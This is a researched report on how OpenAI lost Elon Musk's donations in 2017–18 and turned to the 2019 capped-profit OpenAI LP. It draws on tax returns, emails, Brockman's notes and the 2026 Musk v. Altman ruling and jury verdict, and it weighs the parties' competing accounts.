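# OpenAI's funding gap after Elon Musk's exit and the 2019 capped-profit restructuring

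## What Musk gave OpenAI, when the money stopped and who covered the costs

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a charity in December 2015. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual work, because they wanted someone other than Google to build it. Donations paid for nearly everything in the first years, and Musk was among the largest donors. His quarterly payments stopped in 2017, and he left the board in February 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors could earn returns up to a fixed cap. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. Whether the loss of Musk's donations led OpenAI to seek investors depends first on how much he gave, when the money stopped and who paid instead.

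Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, but Musk wrote in an email that so small a figure would sound "hopeless", suggested announcing $1 billion, and offered to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". OpenAI (2024) published the email shortly after Musk first sued. The launch announcement said that a group of backers, including Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services, had jointly committed $1 billion, and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* instead attributes the whole commitment to Musk. Musk conceded on the witness stand that he had offered to commit up to that sum, according to The Verge's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

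A charity cannot raise money by selling shares, because a share is a claim on future profits and American tax law forbids a charity to pass its profits to private owners. OpenAI's founders had also agreed that it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person", as quoted in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). OpenAI could therefore ask for gifts, borrow, or charge for services, but it could not offer backers a stake in return for risk. By OpenAI's account, the founders ran into this limit in early 2017, when they estimated that the compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) needed for AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. They discussed a for-profit arm that summer but disagreed over who would control it. According to the timeline OpenAI (2024) published that December,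 Musk demanded majority equity and the post of chief executive, whereas the judge's summary says he insisted throughout that OpenAI remain a philanthropic project.

The ruling came in *Musk v. Altman*, the federal lawsuit that Musk filed in August 2024 over OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Most of the figures below come from records that the two sides produced for the case, and the rest come from OpenAI's tax returns. These records establish sums and dates fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence of why Musk stopped paying, and the witnesses who explained it in court had a large stake in the outcome.

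### The payments

Musk gave about $38 million in all. According to the court order on FindLaw, he gave $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 14, 2020, the date of the last payment.

Read literally, those parts do not add up to $38 million. Eight quarterly gifts would make $40 million, and the rent would bring the total to $52.7 million. Subtracting the rent from $38 million leaves about $25 million, or five payments. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects OpenAI's tax returns, lists $13.8 million in contributions from all donors in 2016. No more than two of Musk's $5 million gifts can have reached OpenAI that year, so at least three must have come in 2017. That would fit Musk paying each quarter until late summer and then stopping.

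Musk's money reached OpenAI indirectly. He first paid through YC.org, a charity that received gifts on OpenAI's behalf while OpenAI waited for its own tax-exempt status. Later payments came from donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The donor to such a fund recommends where the money should go, but the sponsoring charity owns it, so a list of OpenAI's formal donors can leave out the person who originally provided the money.

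Older accounts often overstate Musk's donations at about $100 million, a figure he gave in March 2023 when he complained on Twitter about the fate of "a non-profit to which I donated ~$100M" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). A year later, OpenAI put the total at less than $45 million. Musk said under oath that he gave $38 million, and the court order uses the same figure.

Musk's $38 million was less than 4% of the billion he had talked of covering, but it was a large share of OpenAI's actual income. Contributions in 2016 and 2017 totaled $47 million, and his five quarterly gifts alone made up more than half of that. An Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026) described the early OpenAI as "primarily funded by Musk", which is accurate for those two years. From 2016 to 2020, the charity took in about $133 million, of which Musk gave roughly 29%. That total, from all donors, was about 13% of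 the founding pledge.

### When the money stopped

Musk's quarterly gifts ended during the dispute over control. On September 20, 2017, he wrote to the other founders, "I will no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment", and told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That was, at least in words, the answer Musk had asked for, but the only later payments listed in the order are for rent.

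Altman testified that Musk cut off the $5 million gifts after not getting his way, according to The Mendocino Voice. Musk told the court he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's leadership. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

Musk resigned from the board on February 20, 2018, five months after the email (OpenAI's tax return has February 21). OpenAI announced it the same day in a post about new donors. Musk, OpenAI (2018) wrote, "will continue to donate and advise the organization", and the departure would remove a possible conflict of interest as Tesla, Musk's car company, did more AI work of its own. Musk partly kept the promise to donate, paying the rent for another two and a half years. The order puts those later payments at just under $10 million, about a quarter of everything Musk gave. But the post did not mention that Musk's larger donations, worth $20 million a year, had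 already stopped, leaving about $3 million a year.

Musk told the jury that he donated over $10 million more after the others gave assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. This is consistent with the suspension because the rent accounts for all of that money. Just under $10 million of rent came after his resignation, and the rest was a few months' worth from the autumn of 2017.

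Musk stopped funding OpenAI's salaries and computing before he left, but he kept paying for its building until a year and a half after OpenAI LP was formed. The date of his exit is therefore a poor guide to when OpenAI lost his funding.

### Hoffman's bridge

According to OpenAI's March 2024 post, Hoffman covered salaries and operations after Musk withheld funding during the 2017 talks. The post gives no amount, but the journalist Gary Rivlin (2025) writes in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"* that Altman called Hoffman in a panic to say Musk was cutting off support, and Hoffman committed another $10 million.

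Rivlin places the call in 2018, months after the September email. Either that date is imprecise or Hoffman helped twice, first in the autumn of 2017 and again around Musk's resignation, when OpenAI announced that Hoffman was "significantly increasing" an existing contribution. No payment record confirms the reported $10 million or settles its date. At the 2017 rate of spending, it would have covered about four months of OpenAI's costs.

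OpenAI ran short of cash after Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. At trial, Altman recalled "running the org on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash", as quoted in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Altman had reason to make the position sound desperate, but OpenAI's 2018 tax return supports his description. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, OpenAI started that year with $6.5 million in cash, less than three months' spending at the previous year's rate. It also owed $3.0 million, listed as loans from officers and directors. Its total debts had been under $100,000 a year earlier, so somebody close to OpenAI must have lent the money during 2017. The return doesn't name the lender. Altman is a natural guess, but only a guess, because OpenAI's 2016 application for charity status listed a $10 million loan from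 him, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

Altman also described Hoffman's help in a private exchange with Sutskever and Brockman in October 2022, which Heath (2026) printed from the court exhibits in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. Hoffman had by then co-founded Inflection, a rival AI lab, and Sutskever felt betrayed. Altman listed points for and against Hoffman. The first point in his favor was that he "supported us in a moment where no one else would". Altman called that moment "pretty existential" and added, in coarser terms, that OpenAI would otherwise have been in deep trouble. He was defending Hoffman to an angry colleague, which may have affected his wording. But he wrote the message before the lawsuit, to two people who had lived through the same months and would have known if it was untrue.

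### A ten-billion-dollar coin offering

In January 2018, after the quarterly gifts had been suspended, the founders considered raising far more money through an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. ICOs were then a popular way to raise large sums quickly, and buyers did not need to receive shares. According to call notes that OpenAI released in response to Musk's lawsuit, Musk agreed that OpenAI should attempt an ICO for roughly $10 billion (Cryptonewz, 2026), about 350 times what it had spent in all of 2017. The founders discussed the ICO together with a for-profit arm that would support the nonprofit.

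The idea lasted a few weeks, and by the end of the month Musk no longer supported it. OpenAI says Musk had concluded that OpenAI would never raise enough and had decided to concentrate on AI at Tesla. This is OpenAI's account of its legal opponent's reasoning, and it leaves open whether Altman and Brockman had their own doubts about selling tokens. They may have, because according to the court order, Altman was working that same January on a way of raising funds that "does not rely on a public offering", and "public offering" probably refers to the coin sale.

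Musk suspended his gifts in September but was still on calls about how to finance OpenAI four months later.

### The donors of 2018

OpenAI instead asked for more donations. The February 2018 post that announced Musk's resignation also welcomed new donors: Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur; Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve; Michael Seibel of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and the Olympic athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. The post did not list the amounts they gave.

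OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million that year, and Altman testified that it raised just under half. According to The Verge's report of his testimony, the major donors were Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Newell, Amazon Web Services, the Good Ventures foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Alameda Research (the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed) and Fidelity Charitable. Fidelity Charitable manages donor-advised funds, so readers cannot tell from its name whose money it was.

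OpenAI's tax return confirms the total, at $49.9 million, but makes the year look worse than the testimony did. In the return's explanatory note, *Schedule O*, the charity reported that $20 million of this was a gift that an unnamed donor had pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. The audited accounts count that gift in 2017 and show only $30.0 million of revenue for 2018. By that measure, the fundraising drive that followed Musk's departure brought in less than a third of its target.

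Musk's exit may have added to the shortfall by making it harder to raise money from others, beyond the loss of his own gifts. Musk told the court that he had contributed his reputation to OpenAI as well as cash. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman, on the other side of the case, granted that Musk had "a lot of brand value" and said his departure had raised questions about whether OpenAI could raise money alone. But nobody has identified a donor who gave less, or nothing, because Musk had left, so the size of the effect is unknown.

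### Where the money went

Spending nearly doubled in the same year. The tax returns give these totals:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | $33.2 million | $49.9 million |
| Total spending | $28.7 million | $51.5 million |
| Pay and benefits | $15.8 million | $15.4 million |
| All other costs | $12.9 million | $36.1 million |
| Cloud computing (part of other costs) | no more than $12.9 million | $30.6 million |

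OpenAI's spending rose in 2018 entirely because of costs other than pay. Rented computing alone cost more that year than OpenAI had spent on everything in 2017, while total pay fell slightly. Rivlin blames OpenAI's money troubles on the rising costs of both researchers' pay and compute. Pay was high, with Sutskever receiving $1.9 million in 2016, but OpenAI could slow hiring or trim salaries. Researchers who believed that larger training runs produced better systems meant to keep increasing the computing bill.

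At the full rate, Musk's quarterly gifts were worth $20 million a year, about 70% of OpenAI's spending in 2017. Audited figures show that OpenAI spent $21.6 million more than it took in during 2018, so the missing gifts would have covered nearly all of that year's deficit. But another $20 million would have brought the 2018 total to only about $70 million, $30 million short of the target, and the founders had been talking since early 2017 about needing billions of dollars a year.

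## What emails and private notes show about the for-profit plan and Musk's forecast

The founders were planning a for-profit company before Musk suspended his donations in September 2017, so the loss of his money cannot have given them the idea. On July 13, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's employee and go-between with OpenAI, that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now". Eight days later, Brockman emailed Musk a plan: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit AI and hardware company from 2018, and a government project at some later date. Musk replied that he had "a tentative game plan" of his own. OpenAI published both exchanges in December 2024.

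The founders had compute in mind, and they worried more about its cost in later years than in the next one. On July 12, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially. The first step would take at most $12 million for the equipment and $5–6 million to run it for a year. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI.

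They disagreed about how much they could raise in donations. That September, Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also mentioned that a donor named Holden (probably Holden Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board by 2019) might give $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the correspondence, includes her message. None of them expected donations to reach billions, and Musk was the most pessimistic. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting that November, Musk predicted that donors who saw a $10 billion figure would "run to the hills".

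### The fight over control

In August 2017, an OpenAI program beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Six weeks of negotiation followed. In OpenAI's reading, Musk wanted a for-profit as long as he controlled it. Its best evidence is what he wrote on September 13, that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". Two days later, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, or "b-corp" as the founders called it, which is a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its charter.

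Musk's sentence went on, "but this will change quickly". OpenAI published the whole email but left those words out of its summary. Musk described a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman did not trust the promise, and on September 20 they told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgment or understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their own decisions.

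Musk suspended his funding nine minutes after they sent that email. Within the hour, he added that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", because those terms were off the table. If he meant this, he was now using his money to keep OpenAI a nonprofit rather than to win control of a company. OpenAI disputes this and says Zilis said in early October that Musk wanted two more board seats, and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever to stay for some time, as proof of their commitment to the nonprofit.

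According to the January 2026 ruling, Musk insisted throughout on a "philanthropic endeavor". That statement seems to rest on notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI quoted at greater length the day after the ruling in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In the longer passage, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that would also be a b-corp or an ordinary corporation. He also said that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". Musk plainly accepted a for-profit company in September 2017, but that doesn't establish what the others led him to believe after the talks collapsed.

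### The assurances and Brockman's notes

Musk argues that Altman and Brockman kept his support by promising a nonprofit they no longer wanted. Altman had responded to the suspension by saying he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and a day later Zilis passed on the same message from Brockman and Sutskever. She added that the two knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't go off and do something else.

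Brockman's private notes are the best evidence for Musk's side. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, after breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were running a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and expected that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

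Brockman wrote the notes for himself, years before any lawsuit, so they are better evidence of his thinking than anything he said in court. But he was still making up his mind when he wrote them. In the longer extracts that OpenAI published, he weighs whether to accept Musk's conditions. After the line about a lie, he proposes telling Musk instead that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI argues that he was refusing to make a false promise. That is a fair reading of the line, since he wrote that he could not say something and so presumably planned not to say it. It is less helpful in explaining the September assurances, which Musk had already received.

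In the same notes, Brockman ranked a b-corp under suitable control first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting to start something new third. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted the admissions but left out the hesitation. OpenAI restored the hesitation but omitted the question about $1 billion and a later remark that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The notes suggest mixed motives, which neither side has much reason to describe.

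Brockman also estimated in his notes that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Musk's suspended gifts, at $20 million a year, would have covered about 13% of that. The remark about speed is hard to reconcile with Altman's later testimony about a shoestring budget, though OpenAI could have had enough money for its research plans that month and still have been short of cash for the following spring.

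In an email to Musk on January 31, 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI must try its best "to remain a non-profit". He reported an appetite for donations among the people they had approached and a "very large appetite for investments", and said Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

### The Tesla proposal

Musk instead favored moving OpenAI inside Tesla. The founders were discussing this by November 2017, and Brockman noted that they preferred the nonprofit. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, made the fullest argument for the idea. He wrote to Musk on January 31, 2018, that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete with Google on its existing funding. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, and Google's parent company could easily afford it. Karpathy thought a for-profit OpenAI would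 attract investors, but building a product would distract it from research, and the investors might push it in the wrong direction. He suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" by helping Tesla build self-driving cars and using the revenue to pay for AI research.

The ruling attributes the "cash cow" phrase to Musk and dates it to the 2017 discussions, but Karpathy wrote it. Musk forwarded it on February 1, 2018, calling Karpathy "exactly right" and Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". According to OpenAI, merging with Tesla would have brought an immediate $1 billion budget, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. The proposal weakens Musk's later position because Tesla is a for-profit company with duties to its shareholders, as Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out in September 2017. Musk resigned from the board within three weeks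 of forwarding the email.

### The forecast of December 2018

Altman kept in touch with Musk, and on December 17, 2018, told him that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft and that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". He offered to discuss fundraising but said he "would prefer not to put" fundraising or hardware plans "in email". The written record therefore has the least detail about fundraising, the most important subject for this report.

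Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman on December 26, copying Altman and Zilis, under the subject line "I feel I should reiterate". He put the probability of OpenAI "being relevant to DeepMind/Google" without "a dramatic change in execution and ..." at "0%. Not 1%." "Even raising several hundred million won't be enough", he wrote. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind his own SpaceX, and closed with "I really hope I'm wrong." He also lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives the name as "Demis", which must mean Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

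OpenAI left out the condition in the first sentence when it wrote in March 2024 that Musk had left "saying that our probability of success was 0". Musk's 0% applied to an OpenAI that carried on as it was, but OpenAI announced a new structure in March 2019 and secured $1 billion from Microsoft that July. Its later success therefore does not refute his forecast, and nobody can show how OpenAI would have fared if it had kept relying on donations.

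Musk's funding figure is easier to test. "Billions per year" must mean at least $2 billion a year. Microsoft's first $1 billion, agreed seven months after the email, was at most half of that. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost four years after the email, Musk's minimum would have totaled nearly $8 billion, and Microsoft had invested $3 billion. Other investors' money would narrow the gap somewhat, but Musk appears to have overstated how much OpenAI needed immediately.

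Musk was closer about how much money OpenAI would eventually need. Altman wrote in October 2020 that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google are both among the few companies with the strongest AI models. OpenAI is clearly relevant to Google, and it got there by raising the kind of money Musk had said it would need, though later than he had said.

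The for-profit plan predated Musk's email. In March 2018, Zilis told Musk that Altman was considering raising money from four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they invested. In April, she reported that Altman hoped to start a first round within four to six weeks, mostly with Hoffman's money. On August 31, almost four months before Musk's forecast, Altman sent him a term sheet (a short summary of the main investment terms) for OpenAI LP. At most, the forecast encouraged OpenAI to seek larger sums.

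### What Musk was told

Musk received the term sheet but did not reply to it. At trial, he said that he "didn't read the fine print, just the headline", according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026), which dates the document a year too early. The term sheet was apparently four pages long, according to The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026). In an earlier deposition, Musk had said several times that he didn't think he had read it or looked at it closely. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested to the jury that the two accounts differed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

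On March 6, 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. In the covering note, he said that OpenAI had created the capped-profit company and raised a first round, and that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". He also asked for Musk's advice on a possible multi-billion-dollar investment. According to the draft, first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and the new company employed most of OpenAI's staff.

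Musk did not answer that email either. Five days later, he forwarded Altman a Bloomberg story about the new company and asked him to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in the company. Altman replied "on it" within minutes. Musk was responding to the news story, although OpenAI's December 2024 post called the request his "only feedback" on the draft. The request shows that he knew a for-profit arm existed, and he did not object to it in that exchange.

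Musk may not have known how large OpenAI's profits could be. In her ruling, available on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk "the specifics of OpenAI's profit cap", or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" its assets out of the nonprofit. An OpenAI representative testified that the cap was above $250 billion. The draft gave a 100-fold limit, but Musk could not have calculated the total without knowing how much investors had put in. When asked at trial about his earlier testimony that capped profits were acceptable, he answered, "It depends on how high", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

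Musk's first written complaint in the compiled messages came in October 2022, when he told Altman he was disturbed by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the capped-profit company, and that Musk had turned it down.

### The ruling and the verdict

In January 2026, the judge sent the case to trial without deciding who was right. OpenAI had asked her to throw out Musk's claims, and at that stage she had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to him. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She also found real disputes over whether Musk had relied on the assurances and when he had learned the truth.

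The last of these decided the case. Musk had three years to sue for fraud, and he filed in August 2024, so that claim would fail if he discovered the alleged deception, or should have discovered it, before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to the 2019 announcement and to Musk's testimony that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when it announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

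At the end of the trial, the jury considered two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust (misusing money Musk had given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had brought both claims too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day, saying there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", DW reported. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed as a result.

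The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had misled Musk. Their finding is consistent with either OpenAI's innocence or a deception that Musk should have noticed years earlier.

The Decoder reported that Musk announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The jury's verdict may also carry little weight on appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically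 have "no standing" with a higher court. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that, a week after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims.

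## How OpenAI LP capped returns and who controlled it

OpenAI created its for-profit company almost six months before announcing it. It registered OpenAI LP in Delaware on September 19, 2018, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk. That was 19 days after Altman sent Musk the term sheet. OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership on March 11, 2019, when it had around 100 employees.

OpenAI said it made the change because it expected to spend billions of dollars on compute and staff in the coming years and wanted to offer employees "startup-like equity". In the counterclaims, OpenAI said its board had been looking in 2018 for a structure that could attract $10 billion, the sum Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought AGI would require. That was nearly 200 times what the charity spent that year. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, needed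 over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in mid-2018. The board could not have known that figure when it approved the partnership, but OpenAI was already arguing that it needed much more computing power. On the day of the announcement, Sutskever wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment", as quoted by TechCrunch.

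Musk's donations could have helped with compute, but not with equity, which a charity cannot offer.

### Who ran the partnership

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP, and the investors and employees were limited partners. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company.

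The company's main legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that commits OpenAI to ensuring AGI benefits all of humanity. Every limited partner signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, investors also learned that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash in research. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if that left investors with nothing.

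Only a minority of board members could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Those members could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including decisions about payouts.

OpenAI's announcement lists eight directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees, and the other five were Hoffman, Karnofsky, Zilis, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. TechCrunch's report from the time lists Sue Yoon instead of Zilis, so either TechCrunch made a mistake or OpenAI later changed its page. The difference matters a little because Zilis worked for Musk.

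Brockman was one of the directors with a stake. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he testified that he received it in 2018, when there was no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially. By the time of the trial, it was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The rules barred him from voting on payouts, but the announcement does not specify who would decide which other votes involved a conflict. A decision to release a product sooner, for example, could affect both the mission and the value of his stake.

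Other directors' interests were harder to classify. Hoffman's charitable foundation, rather than Hoffman himself, invested in OpenAI LP. Altman counted as a director without a stake, but Helen Toner, who joined the board later, testified that the directors discovered he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies, and had not told them. Heath printed her testimony from the court exhibits.

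OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire the chief executive, but when it fired Altman in November 2023, it could not keep him out. The board had not consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as GeekWire reported from the court records. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to hire them. Four days after the firing, OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board, after Microsoft's executives had given their views on candidates. The directors who fired him had also been poorly informed about the company. McCauley and Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from social media.

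The limited partners had some power too. Major decisions needed their approval, which gave Microsoft an effective veto once it had invested.

### The first investors

Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures, invested alongside Hoffman's foundation. The firm put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Lazarus (2026) in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*. This was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made in 40 years. He sent his investors a letter apologizing and saying he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked.

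Khosla says that Altman went looking for a rescuer after Musk failed to provide the $1 billion and insisted on control. This account is unusually direct, but Khosla was describing Altman's motives from the outside, years later, and has made a great deal of money from OpenAI. Because the for-profit plan predated Musk's withdrawal, Khosla's account is better evidence that the withdrawal added urgency to Altman's search for investors than that it caused the search.

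OpenAI apparently hoped for a much larger first round than it got. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that he learned over dinner with Altman in late 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million, GeekWire reported. Microsoft's $1 billion later made up 85% of the limited partners' contributions. If that share counts the full $1 billion, the other limited partners had contributed only about $176 million.

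### What a 100x cap allowed

Under the 100x cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.2 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $200 million. Khosla's $50 million investment could return up to $5 billion.

The 100x figure applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and said it expected the multiple to fall in later rounds as the company made progress and the risk declined. Microsoft's cap in July 2019 was 20x. OpenAI also capped employees' returns but did not give the terms in its announcement.

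### The $250 billion and $500 billion totals

The announcement also left out the total that the limited partners could receive before the nonprofit got the excess. Two very different totals came out through the lawsuit.

The larger one comes from a message that Scott sent to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, after a dinner with Altman in November 2018. Scott wrote that investment returns were "capped at $500B" and that anything above this would go to the charity. He referred to OpenAI reaching $500 billion in returns, so he probably meant a proposed limit for the whole company. Heath presents the figure as the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion, which cannot be right. Microsoft had not yet agreed to invest, and the filing in which Musk's lawyers quoted the message puts Microsoft's eventual cap at 2,000% of its investment, or $20 billion.

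How Altman arrived at $500 billion is unknown. Zilis had reported in March 2018 that Altman was considering a 50x cap, which would come to $500 billion on the $10 billion that the founders wanted, but this may be a coincidence. Scott was passing on a conversation, so his message is evidence of what Altman proposed, not of what investors signed.

The smaller total, "north of $250 billion", comes from the OpenAI representative's testimony, given after Musk sued in 2024. Gonzalez Rogers included it in a passage about 2019 in her ruling, published on FindLaw, but the ruling does not specify when this cap applied or which investors it covered.

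The investments known from 2019 are too small to explain it. If every investor except Microsoft had a 100x cap on their combined $176 million, they could have received up to $17.6 billion. Microsoft's $20 billion would bring the total to about $38 billion. Employees and the nonprofit also held capped interests that would add to this, but their size is unknown.

The figure fits the arrangements of 2023 much better. Musk's lawyers put the total return due to outside investors under that year's agreement at $261 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) summarizes leaked documents under which Microsoft would receive $92 billion in profits plus its $13 billion back, and other investors would receive up to $150 billion. These sums total $255 billion. The OpenAI representative was probably describing the cap as it stood in 2023 or later, though the ruling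 leaves this unclear.

### What moved out of the charity

OpenAI said in March 2019 that the partnership employed "most of our staff" and would continue the nonprofit's research, but did not mention who would own that research. According to the ruling, which gives no exact date, all the employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed by then moved to the for-profit sometime after the partnership was created. OpenAI said the nonprofit continued to govern the company, run educational programs and host policy initiatives.

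A charity cannot simply give its property to a company with private investors, so what the nonprofit received in return matters. In its letter to the attorney general, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit got a capped stake in the partnership equal to the fair market value of the assets, based on an independent valuation that the board had requested. The nonprofit also had the right to everything above the caps. OpenAI described what was transferred as "certain assets", a much milder phrase than "substantially all", and did not disclose the valuation.

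Even an honest valuation would probably have been low, because Khosla's investment valued the entire company at $1 billion and OpenAI had no commercial products. If OpenAI became enormously valuable, most of the nonprofit's reward would have to come from its right to profits above the investors' caps, and every increase in those caps made that right worth less.

### The argument over the cap in 2019

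Critics immediately objected that a 100x cap would hardly restrain anyone. TechCrunch reported concerns that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. Those caps would have limited returns on a $10 million investment to $100 million or $200 million, instead of $1 billion.

OpenAI answered that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. On that assumption, even investors who received 100 times their money would take a small part of the total. The argument depends on AGI being worth that much. If OpenAI became a very successful technology company but didn't create that much value, its first investors might never reach the cap, in which case the nonprofit would get nothing from their share.

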